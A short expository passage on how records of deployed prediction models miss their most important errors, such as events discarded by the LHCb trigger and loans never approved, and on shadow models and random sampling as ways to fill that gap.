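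Records of models in service also omit many of the most important mistakes. The trigger deletes the events it rejects, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and malware that every detector misses may never appear in the records.

Operators could fill much of this gap by running an unconstrained model in the background and recording its outputs without acting on them. They would also need to keep a random sample of cases regardless of either model's output. LHCb already collects something close to such a sample, and Evans and colleagues used about 9 million of these events to set their thresholds. A lender would have to approve some loans at random, which costs money when borrowers default. For a building controller, running a second model in the background can show which model forecasts better but not which would keep the room more comfortable, because the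 room responds only to the heating it receives.
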